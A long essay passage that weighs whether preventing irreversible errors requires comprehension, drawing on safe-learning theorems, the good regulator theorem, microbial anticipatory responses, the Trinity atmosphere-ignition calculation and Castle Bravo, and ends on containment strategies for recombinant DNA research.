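| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Increase in rounds that halves both |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times |
| 2 | 64 times |
| 5 | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 4.2 million times |

So the guarantee means little for a learner that works from camera images, unless a few numbers capture what matters in them.

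The 2024 paper deals only with survival. In the 2025 paper the learner must also earn rewards, its actions affect which situations come later, and nobody resets it. Regret now compares the learner's whole history with the mentor's, so a learner in a trap that the mentor avoided adds to its regret every round. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's added risk is at most R under every assignment of risks that fits the assumption, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1)·R. This holds because a learner whose actions have nearly the same effects as the mentor's ends up in much the same states. Average regret therefore falls about as fast as the added risk, which answers a question that Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open.

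### Where asking fails

These guarantees also require that the mentor's behaviour be simple enough to learn. The learner must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, the policies "heat whenever the water is below a certain temperature", with one policy for each temperature, form a class with a VC dimension of 1. The situations must also be reasonably spread out, or the class must meet a stricter condition.

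Plaut and colleagues show that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, a learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose situations are spread evenly along a line of length 1, divided into a million equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help in the other sections. With 100,000 questions, the learner can ask in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. If L is 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 4 million. But over 100 million rounds the learner guesses wrong about 45 million times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

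Asking a mentor for help also fails without local generalization. Suppose the mentor takes the same action everywhere except in one narrow section, and any wrong action is fatal. This pattern is simple, but a learner that rarely asks will probably never ask in that section, and it will eventually have to act there.

The assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice. Measuring distances perfectly amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, which Plaut and colleagues acknowledge is a major open problem. A learner that matches its mentor is also only as safe as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to have the mentor act rather than veto the learner's proposals. A mentor may never take a dangerous series of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar, but may still fail to recognise the danger when the learner begins it.

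### Learning alone, with the option of doing nothing

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, which earns 0 and gives no information. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner starts from one familiar situation in which acting earns a positive reward, and the reward from acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. If acting earns 0.5 in the familiar situation and L is 0.1, then at a distance of 10 it cannot lose more than 0.5, so the learner can risk a trial there. The algorithm acts only within a trusted distance, and only where earlier results have not shown that acting does harm. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret shrinks to zero.

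The problem of the two doors comes back when every situation is far from the familiar one. Suppose all the situations in a run of T rounds lie at distance T from it. In one world acting always earns 1, and in another it loses about L·T. Trying even once risks that loss, while never trying may forgo a total reward of T. Whatever the learner does, its regret in one of the worlds grows at least in proportion to T.

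Abstaining protects a learner from fatal mistakes only if doing nothing is safe. A driver at 100 kilometres an hour cannot safely do nothing, and leaving the heater off when a cold flask goes into the water bath kills the culture.

### What has to come from outside

A learner can count on avoiding a fatal mistake only if some of its knowledge comes from outside its own trials, such as from a prior, a set of safe states or a mentor. Its trials can extend that knowledge, as the rover's do, but only under an assumption about how harmless situations relate to dangerous ones. The learner cannot safely test that assumption where it matters most.

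Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child could break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

The theorems do not require anyone to understand the traps. The learner in Plaut and colleagues' proofs copies answers and measures distances, and its mentor could be a list of instructions from people who had watched others die. In the proofs, such a list is as good as a mentor who knows why each instruction works, provided it has a safe answer for every situation that comes up. Whether a list could include a safe answer for a danger nobody has met is a separate question.

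## The argument that irreversible errors make comprehension necessary

If a learner can stay safe by following a list of instructions, it isn't obvious that anyone has to understand the dangers on the list. The argument that someone must understand them has six steps.

1. An error-controlled regulator acts only after an error has begun.
2. Some errors are irreversible, or become visible too late for anyone to correct them.
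3. A regulator must therefore prevent these errors in advance.
4. To prevent an error, a regulator must predict it.
5. Reliable prediction in untried conditions requires comprehension, which means knowing why the system behaves as it does.
6. Safe regulation of a system that allows such errors therefore requires comprehension.

The first two steps hold, except that a regulator with memory can use past errors to avoid repeating them. The argument then depends on to what extent prevention requires prediction and prediction requires comprehension.

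### Preventing an error without predicting it

Even if an irreversible error has to be prevented in advance, preventing it may not require a prediction. A 99-litre water bath protects its culture from a one-litre cold flask whenever the flask arrives, so nobody has to predict when that will be. A laboratory could also ban cold flasks from the room.

A buffer works only if the disturbance stays below a certain size. If somebody puts a ten-litre flask at 4 °C into the 99-litre bath, the mixture settles just below 34 °C and the culture dies. Whoever chose the size of the bath was relying on no flask that large being added. Knowing such a limit is less demanding than predicting which flask will be added and when, and the limit is often easy to establish. If the laboratory's refrigerator holds nothing larger than two litres, the mixture can't fall below 36.3 °C.

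Setting the limit may still require some comprehension. The bath can absorb 8.7 kilograms of water at 0 °C before the culture dies, but only 2.6 kilograms of ice, because ice also takes up heat as it melts. A technician who did not know this would overestimate the safe amount of ice by a factor of more than three.

A ban on flasks needs no such calculation, but people lose whatever they used the flasks for, and the ban doesn't protect against a heater burning out. Blanket measures therefore refute the argument only where people can accept what they lose and know roughly how bad the disturbance can get.

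### What the good regulator theorem proves

The theorem in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, is much weaker than the title. The title appears to establish that a regulator needs a model of what it regulates, which seems natural where no blanket measure will do.

Conant and Ashby start with a system whose states S occur with fixed probabilities, a regulator with responses R, and a rule that gives the outcome Z for each combination of state and response. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping

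h: S → R,

so that each state of the system has exactly one response.

The proof supposes that a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more likely outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. For example, two outcomes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.88 at 0.7 and 0.3. An optimal regulator may still vary its response if the variation doesn't affect the outcome, as when a technician tosses a coin to choose between two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". If the technician always uses the left-hand heater, the outcome is the same and the response becomes a function of the state.

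So the theorem rules out pointless randomness but does not require different responses to different states. Suppose the bath has a lid that holds the water at 36.5 °C in a draught, in still air and in sunlight. A regulator that always keeps the lid on is optimal, since the outcome never varies, and its mapping sends all three conditions to "lid on". By Conant and Ashby's definition, this regulator is a model of the conditions in the room, though nobody could learn anything about them from it.

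The theorem also applies to error-controlled regulators, as Conant and Ashby point out, so it can't show that preventing errors requires a model and correcting them does not. They thought it changed the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory", and added that the model might simply have developed while people improved the regulator. Many regulators do come about this way, but the theorem requires only a fixed set of responses, which need not predict anything.

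Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, use "model" in a different sense and prove a result that covers every successful regulator, including the unnecessarily complex ones. They count a regulator as good if there is some set of acceptable joint states of regulator and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then list, for each internal state of the regulator, the environment states that can occur alongside it, and treat the list as the regulator's belief about its environment. They prove that after each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every environment state that someone reasoning from the old list would still consider possible.

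Suppose, for example, that a thermostat controls the heater in a bath, which warms by half a degree a minute with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 37 °C and on at 36 °C. At the start of each minute, the water is at 36 or 36.5 °C if the heater is on, and at 36.5 or 37 °C if it is off. An observer may therefore say that the thermostat "believes" one or the other, and these beliefs will always be true.

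But a doorstop also passes this test. It has only one internal state, so its supposed belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and accept that some models are trivial. They stress that the observer chooses the interpretation, and they don't think their theorem requires a designer to start by building a model. The observer must also know how the environment behaves before assigning these beliefs, so all the knowledge in them may be the observer's.

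### Agents that must have learned a model

A theorem with a stronger conclusion must assume more of the regulator than success at one task. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of a sequence of stages. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. This is less than comprehension, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that such a model need capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

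They show that an observer can extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as "heat the water a hundred times and have the heater fail at most k times" and "heat it a hundred times and have it fail more than k times". A competent agent picks the goal that is easier to achieve. If its choice switches when k is about ten, the heater must fail about one time in ten. If the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, on goals of up to n stages, the error in the estimate is at most

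√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With 101 stages and δ at 0.1, the observer can estimate this heater's failure rate to within 4.5 percentage points. The agent's behaviour therefore contains that information, whether or not its designers intended it to.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that good average performance is enough, even for an agent that chooses partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the original theorem to agents that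 can't observe the whole state.

These theorems support the claim that broad competence requires prediction, but they leave out the cases that matter most here, including regulators that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its behaviour need not contain any information about the probabilities. Nayebi connects this to Conant and Ashby, noting that a constant policy, like leaving the lid on, can be enough for immediate control but fails once a task takes several coordinated steps.

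The theorem also leaves a gap for rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound above is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires. The bound rules this out only for agents that are competent at goals of more than 2,200 stages.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent's model is generally accurate only in parts, and that an agent often succeeds with a model that is completely wrong about things its tasks don't depend on. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses based only on the goal and the present state can't stay close to the best possible performance on every goal as goals get longer. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete a certain step is only 37% as likely to complete it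 a hundred times in a row.

The knowledge an agent needs also depends on how its designers state its goals. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world if its goals concern only its own observations. For example, a regulator that must keep a thermometer's reading at 37 °C needs to know about the thermometer, but not necessarily about the culture.

The most serious gap is that all four papers assume the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible errors. The proofs depend on this assumption because the agent must be able to return to the same state and repeat the same action many times, which it can't do if the action is fatal. Richens and colleagues suggest that a risk of death might force an agent to solve its tasks without repeated attempts, and so to learn a world model. That may be how animals came to have such models,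 but the theorem doesn't cover a world in which the agent can die.

Avoiding a trap can take very little knowledge. Suppose a button does nothing useful and kills whoever presses it either 1% or 50% of the time. The best policy in both cases is never to press it, so an agent can follow that policy without knowing which probability is correct.

### A theorem about changed conditions

A theorem supports the claim that untried conditions call for comprehension. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally connected variables. Somebody then changes the environment, for example by fixing one variable at a new value. If the agent still decides nearly optimally after every such change, and after every random mixture of such changes, an observer can reconstruct from its decisions an approximate causal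 model of everything that affects its success. The model becomes exact as the decisions become optimal.

A causal model of this kind is close to comprehension, because it predicts the consequences of changes that nobody has made. It is also more than the agents in the 2025 paper need. Suppose the water's temperature and the number on a display always move together. An agent might achieve every goal in an unchanged laboratory without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know if somebody put a warm thumb on the sensor, which would change the number without changing the water's temperature.

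Two assumptions limit how far this theorem supports the argument. The first is that the agent's decision does not influence the parts of the environment that determine its success. This holds for forecasting and diagnosis but not for regulation, since a heater is useful only because it warms the water. The second is that the agent copes with a far wider range of changes than any real regulator meets and, in the idealised setting of the proof, knows which change has occurred. A regulator that copes only with the changes that actually happen might need much less comprehension.

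### Microbes that prepare for what comes next

Bacteria can anticipate a change with much less than comprehension. When *Escherichia coli* enters a mammal's mouth, it warms to 37 °C at once and runs short of oxygen later, in the gut. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, asked whether the bacteria use the warmth as a sign that oxygen is about to run out. They grew *E. coli* in vessels where they could control temperature and oxygen separately, and measured gene activity across the whole genome. Warming the bacteria from 25 to 37 °C switched off many of the genes for using oxygen, even though oxygen was plentiful.

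The table gives the correlation between the bacteria's response to losing oxygen and their responses to other changes.

| Change | Correlation with the response to losing oxygen |
|---|---|
| Warming from 25 to 37 °C | +0.39 |
| Osmotic stress | +0.11 |
| Ultraviolet light | −0.06 |
| Regaining oxygen | −0.50 |

The weak correlations for osmotic stress and ultraviolet light make a general alarm response unlikely. An unavoidable chemical link between heat and oxygen is also unlikely, because the responses to warmth and oxygen loss quickly became decoupled when the bacteria evolved in an environment where one no longer followed the other.

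The same team simulated evolving networks of genes and proteins to test whether chemistry this simple could produce prediction. In one simulated world, food arrived some time after either of two signals appeared alone, but not after both appeared together. Random mutation and selection produced a network that prepared for food at the right times. Only 11 of its 31 connections were essential.

Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, studied how *E. coli* responds to lactose and maltose. In the gut, the bacteria meet lactose first and maltose about three hours later, according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. Lactose switches on the genes for digesting both sugars, but maltose does not switch on the lactose genes. National Geographic's *Microcosm Week* reports that bacteria fed lactose first then grew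 faster on maltose, and that other sugars gave no such advantage. *Biological Prescience* notes that the experimenters didn't directly measure how quickly the bacteria made the maltose enzyme, but the faster growth is good evidence that the preparation is useful. Mitchell and colleagues found a similar one-way pattern in yeast, where stresses typical of early fermentation give resistance to later ones.

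In these cases, being unprepared mostly slows growth. Other microbes prepare for more dangerous conditions. *Glucose-enhanced oxidative stress resistance* reports that the fungus *Candida albicans* becomes more resistant to oxidative stress after exposure to glucose, which helps it survive while infecting the body. The Institute for Systems Biology's *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly exposed yeast to caffeine and then to a toxin. Within as few as 50 generations, caffeine alone triggered protection against the toxin.

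The evidence comes from only a few systems. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* reported that only two earlier studies had found such behaviour in *E. coli*. But one sound case is enough to refute the claim that prediction always requires comprehension, and there are several. Yeast can protect itself from a lethal error before it happens without understanding what caffeine is, which is an example of what Dennett calls "competence without comprehension".

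### What the preparation cost

A defender of the argument can reply that this competence evolved through earlier deaths. As an invented example, suppose a population of ten million yeast cells, of which one in a million initially responds to caffeine, is exposed to a toxin that kills three quarters of ordinary cells but only half of those that respond. After each exposure, the survivors multiply until the population returns to ten million. The ratio of responding to ordinary cells doubles each time, so after 20 exposures about half the population responds. By then, nearly 150 million cells have died.

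Inherited responses also fail when events stop following the sequence they fit. The *E. coli* that Tagkopoulos and colleagues warmed in plentiful oxygen prepared for an oxygen shortage that did not come. When Mitchell and colleagues kept *E. coli* on lactose without maltose, the bacteria lost their response to lactose, which National Geographic reports took 500 generations. Such fixed responses have the weakness that Rosen described, since only another round of selection can revise them.

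Some cues are more dependable than others. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes yeast that prepare to run out of their preferred nutrient when its level is low or falling. This cue is tied to the cause of the shortage, because a cell consuming a limited supply will run out. A response to falling nutrient levels could therefore work even in a vessel no yeast has ever lived in. Lactose is a less dependable cue for maltose, because it only precedes maltose in the gut and doesn't cause it to appear. A biologist who knows why each cue works can tell which one is dependable, but the cell has no way to do so.

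This changes what the fifth step can establish. A prediction about untried conditions can be right without comprehension, either because the cue happens to be tied to the cause or by luck. But without comprehension, nobody has good grounds beforehand to expect it to be right. Trials could supply those grounds for yeast, though many cells would die, but not for a system that exists in one copy and would not survive the first failure.

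### Whose comprehension is needed

The regulator itself may not need to comprehend anything. The engineers who derived the heat exchanger's steam rule had all the comprehension required, and they applied it before they switched the controller on. That comprehension need not be very deep either. Cifuentes mentions a test for prime numbers that uses random choices and some well-known facts of arithmetic, while the best-known method without random choices relies on more advanced theory. A computer can run either one without understanding why it works.

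A designer's comprehension covers only the conditions the design takes into account. When another condition arises, an overseer who comprehends the system can work out a response if the point of no return is hours away. If it is seconds away, the regulator has to work out the response itself, unless the designer has already provided one.

| Regulator | Who comprehends the system | When conditions go beyond what it was made for |
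|---|---|---|
| Yeast that responds to caffeine | Nobody involved | Many cells die until selection produces a new response |
| Steam controller | Its designers | It applies the old rule until a person steps in |
| Technician who knows about melting | The regulator itself | The technician can work out a new response |
| Machine with a model that no person understands | At most the machine | It may respond correctly, but nobody can say beforehand whether it will |

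The last case is no longer hypothetical. Richens and colleagues mention AI systems that solve prediction problems in domains people can't yet model, and note that it is hard to audit or correct an agent that knows more about its environment than its supervisor does. If the machine's model is right, the culture survives whether or not anyone understands why. But somebody has to decide whether to put the machine in charge, and its record so far may not be enough evidence for that decision.

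Richens and colleagues propose extracting the machine's world model from its behaviour, which would help people check plans against it. They note that their theorem shows only that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. People may also be unable to understand the extracted model. For their test environment, it is a table of 2,000 probabilities. A system with 100 on-off variables has about 10³⁰ states, and nobody could read a table of that size, let alone see from it why the system behaves as it does.

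An overseer also can't answer every question from a complete table. Nayebi proves that knowing exactly how likely each action is to lead to each outcome does not, in general, determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. After a culture died, the table would give the odds for each heater setting, but it might not show whether another setting would have saved that culture.

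Checking the machine's model also requires knowledge of the system. Lu and colleagues give a procedure for certifying that an agent's model is accurate about a particular step. The procedure takes the step's true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. An overseer can therefore certify the model only for steps whose probabilities they already know, and they rarely know the probability of a step into a trap.

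A narrower form of the argument holds. Suppose a system with no spare copy faces an error that would be irreversible. Suppose also that no practical buffer or ban would prevent the error, and that no earlier cases, inherited response or experienced mentor offers a guide to it. Preventing the error then requires a prediction about untried conditions. People have good grounds to rely on that prediction only if someone who can still affect the outcome, whether by designing the regulator or by intervening in time, understands why the system behaves as it does. That person needs to understand only the part of the system that leads to the error, and to know where their explanation stops applying. A machine could make the prediction, but whoever puts it in charge would still need to understand enough to judge the machine's model, or they would be relying on luck.

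## How far to trust understanding that cannot be tested by failure

Someone who understands a system can still be wrong about it. Errors usually expose such mistakes, but if the first error would be fatal, their understanding has to be right beforehand. Physicists working on nuclear weapons twice had to rely on calculation before a test. They were right in 1945 that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but in 1954 they underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb by a factor of more than two.

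### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat more air, so the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, estimated how often two nitrogen nuclei would fuse. He found it "just incredibly unlikely", he recalled in an interview Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

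According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had to assume a value. LA-602, a report written a year after the first bomb test, Trinity, sets out the argument in detail. In it, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller (1946) adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they met with enough energy, and that every reaction would release as much energy as the most dangerous of the likely reactions.

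They then compared this energy with what the hot air would lose. Electrons in very hot air give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays remove it. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose. It was narrowest just above 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

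No bomb could have heated enough air to 100 billion degrees. The products of fusion can travel about 57 metres through air before they give up their energy, so the reaction could sustain itself only in a hot region with a radius of at least 57 metres. Heating that much air to that temperature would take more than a million times the energy that Trinity released.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still regretted the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and allowed a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions, and nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than their report had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke add that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered, so they had little reason to hope for a particular answer.

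These measurements came too late for Trinity. The earlier argument was strong because it needed only an upper limit. The physicists could have been wrong about fusion by a large factor and still been right that the air would not burn.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation and reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

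Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call false the usual explanation that the designers overlooked a reaction in part of the fuel. In that reaction, fast neutrons split lithium-7, one of the two isotopes in natural lithium, and make tritium, which fuses easily. Modern calculations at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own programs. The usual explanation is still plausible, because physicists' estimate of how often the reaction happens rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully known.

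The test therefore showed the designers that their calculation was wrong, but not where. For decades afterwards, many people accepted an explanation that was also wrong.

The high yield was not the main reason for the islanders' exposure either. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue in *Castle Bravo*, an official US history, that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, because the size of the cloud depends only weakly on yield. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of nearly the same size. Kunkle worked at the laboratory that designed the bomb, but measurements support the argument, since every Bikini test in the series left detectable contamination on Rongelap, one of the inhabited atolls.

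The designers had also calculated beforehand that 15 megatons was possible, though unlikely. The scientists in charge planned for their staff's safety using the maximum yield rather than the expected one. For the islanders' safety, they relied on a forecast of where the fallout would go, and the forecast was wrong.

Bravo's designers were trying to predict a specific yield, so any error in their model became an error in the prediction, just as a feedforward controller's model error remains in its output. An error as large as theirs would have exceeded the narrowest margin in the ignition calculation, 1.6, but no bomb could reach the temperature at which that margin applied. After Bravo, physicists could measure the yield, map the fallout and revise their models, whereas nobody would have survived the ignition of the atmosphere to correct the calculation.

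### The chance that the argument is flawed

Bethe told Horgan that before the Trinity test he had been completely certain it would not ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton, one of the project's leaders, had put the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million (other accounts say three in a million). Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever".

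Even a proof that something is impossible is only as good as its reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A).

An expert's calculation gives only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total is

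0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Lowering the claimed risk barely reduces the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with that figure reduces the total by only 0.1 per cent.

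Ord and colleagues think that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw in an argument is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals' papers do, and many other papers have flaws that don't warrant retraction. Longer arguments also have more places to go wrong. An analysis of an earlier collider had about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

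A flaw may lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and checking his arithmetic would not have corrected the estimate, because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactive decay. Ord and colleagues use Bravo as their example of a faulty model and blame lithium-7. According to Bates and Chadwick's account, that diagnosis is mistaken, but the experts still predicted wrongly even though they knew the stakes were high.

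### A number nobody knows

An obvious objection to the formula is that P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. The table keeps the claimed risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
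| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The formula therefore cannot give us the true risk, but it shows that people who accept the expert's figure are also guessing, since they must believe that the risk would be well below one in a million even if the argument were flawed.

Ord and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, starting from an acceptable number of expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider, the probability that it destroys the Earth must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of destroying the Earth if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. Anyone who thinks the collider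 is safe enough then has to defend that limit.

Such a claim can be reasonable, because a flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. The earlier collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so they would see a long survival even if it were rare. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

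The best way to justify a low value for P(X|not A) is with a second argument that would still hold if the first failed. If the physicists had miscalculated the energy that hot air loses as X-rays, the bomb would still have been far too weak to heat enough air. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Real arguments often share a theory or a data set, so a second argument usually helps less than this.

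Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one won't end the world. They see no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. A new experiment that creates extreme conditions is different if it could credibly cause harm that doing nothing would avoid.

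### Why success teaches so little

The atmosphere did not ignite at Trinity, but this added very little support to the calculation. Suppose again that the argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it was flawed, the test had a one in a thousand chance of causing disaster. After one uneventful test, the chance of a flaw falls from 0.001 to 0.000999. After a thousand such tests, each with the same independent risk, it is still 0.00037. Even this small reassurance is doubtful when a disaster would leave no observers, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave.

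Testing alone is also an impractical way to confirm that a risk is very small. With no theory to rely on, it would take about three billion trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that a risk was below one in a billion.

Prevention removes still more evidence. Suppose a technician warms the water bath whenever someone brings in a cold flask, and the culture has survived every time. The record of survival would look the same if the flasks had never been dangerous, so it doesn't test the technician's belief that an unheated bath would kill the culture. Ashby's provider, whose family never went hungry, had the same problem. Perfect prevention leaves no errors to learn from, whereas an error-controlled regulator at least lets small ones through.

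A model can then become outdated without anyone noticing, and people may decide that a precaution is unnecessary because nothing has gone wrong. Something similar happened before Bravo. In November 1952 the United States tested its first large hydrogen device, Mike, with a yield of 10.4 megatons. Planners cleared their staff from the atoll and moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. The measured fallout was puzzlingly small. Officials planning the 1954 series judged the earlier fears unrealistic and, with smaller budgets, tried to avoid evacuating anyone. Kunkle and Ristvet quote a historian who called this the "misleading lessons from MIKE".

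The evacuation had not caused the low readings, and the officials were right to take measurements seriously, but they relied too heavily on one test. If half of all such tests would contaminate inhabited islands, a single test would still have an even chance of leaving them clean.

One advantage of evacuation as a precaution is that the fallout can still be measured. Stopping the disturbance itself, for example by cancelling the test, protects people better but leaves nothing to measure.

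### What can still be tested

When a whole system cannot be tested to failure, experimenters can still test its parts, as Oak Ridge did for nitrogen fusion. In July 1954 Los Alamos estimated the rate of the lithium-7 reaction to within 8% of the modern value. But tests of parts can miss errors in how the parts combine, or in parts that nobody thought to test. If Bates and Chadwick are right, the correct figure for lithium-7 would not have fixed the prediction for Bravo.

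A model can also make predictions about harmless cases. Ord and colleagues suggest that a model of a rare disaster should predict how often smaller, more common ones occur, so that people can compare the prediction with the record. The technician can go further and test the fatal disturbance at full strength by putting a huge cold flask into a bath with no culture in it.

No one can clear the Earth of people before a dangerous test, but natural events elsewhere sometimes provide similar evidence. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, often with more energy than any collider can produce. The comparison is imperfect because cosmic rays strike matter at rest. Anything dangerous they created would be moving fast and might pass through harmlessly, whereas a collider could create the same thing at much lower speed. Physicists therefore had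 to add arguments about what would slow the faster particles down.

Evidence from harmless cases supports a model of dangerous ones only to the extent that the same causes operate in both. The technician's chart of cold flasks, for example, could not be used to predict the effect of ice. Comprehension helps because someone who knows about melting can choose a relevant harmless test, such as putting a small piece of ice in the bath.

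Other people can also repeat the analysis independently, as Livermore did for Los Alamos. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that it is real, and that each team then criticise the other's work. This can catch slips and wishful thinking, though both teams may share a mistaken theory.

Near misses are valuable because they show that a danger is real and that a model was wrong, without the full harm of a disaster. The Bravo test was a near miss for its staff. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had told planners to keep aircraft far enough away for a yield above 15 megatons, more than twice the prediction. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths. If Ogle had trusted the best estimate, the staff might have been too close when they discovered the error.

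## Keeping errors small, contained and reversible

When nobody understands a system well enough to rule out a fatal error, people can sometimes change the system so that the error would no longer be fatal, and then learn by trial and error. William Ogle, for example, could keep aircraft far enough from the Bravo bomb without knowing why it might exceed its predicted yield.

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) recommend a general policy: when trial and error doesn't suit a problem, decision makers should "create conditions that make it more appropriate". The two political scientists, who had worked for Lindblom, wanted to know why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect.

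### Containment first, then trials

Their best example is recombinant DNA research, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s many scientists feared that an altered bacterium might escape a laboratory and start an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned six classes of experiment, including any that would give drug resistance to disease-causing organisms, and graded the others by hazard. The most hazardous permitted experiments required laboratories with air locks and equipment to decontaminate the air. Researchers also had to use approved bacteria, usually K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that survives poorly outside the laboratory.

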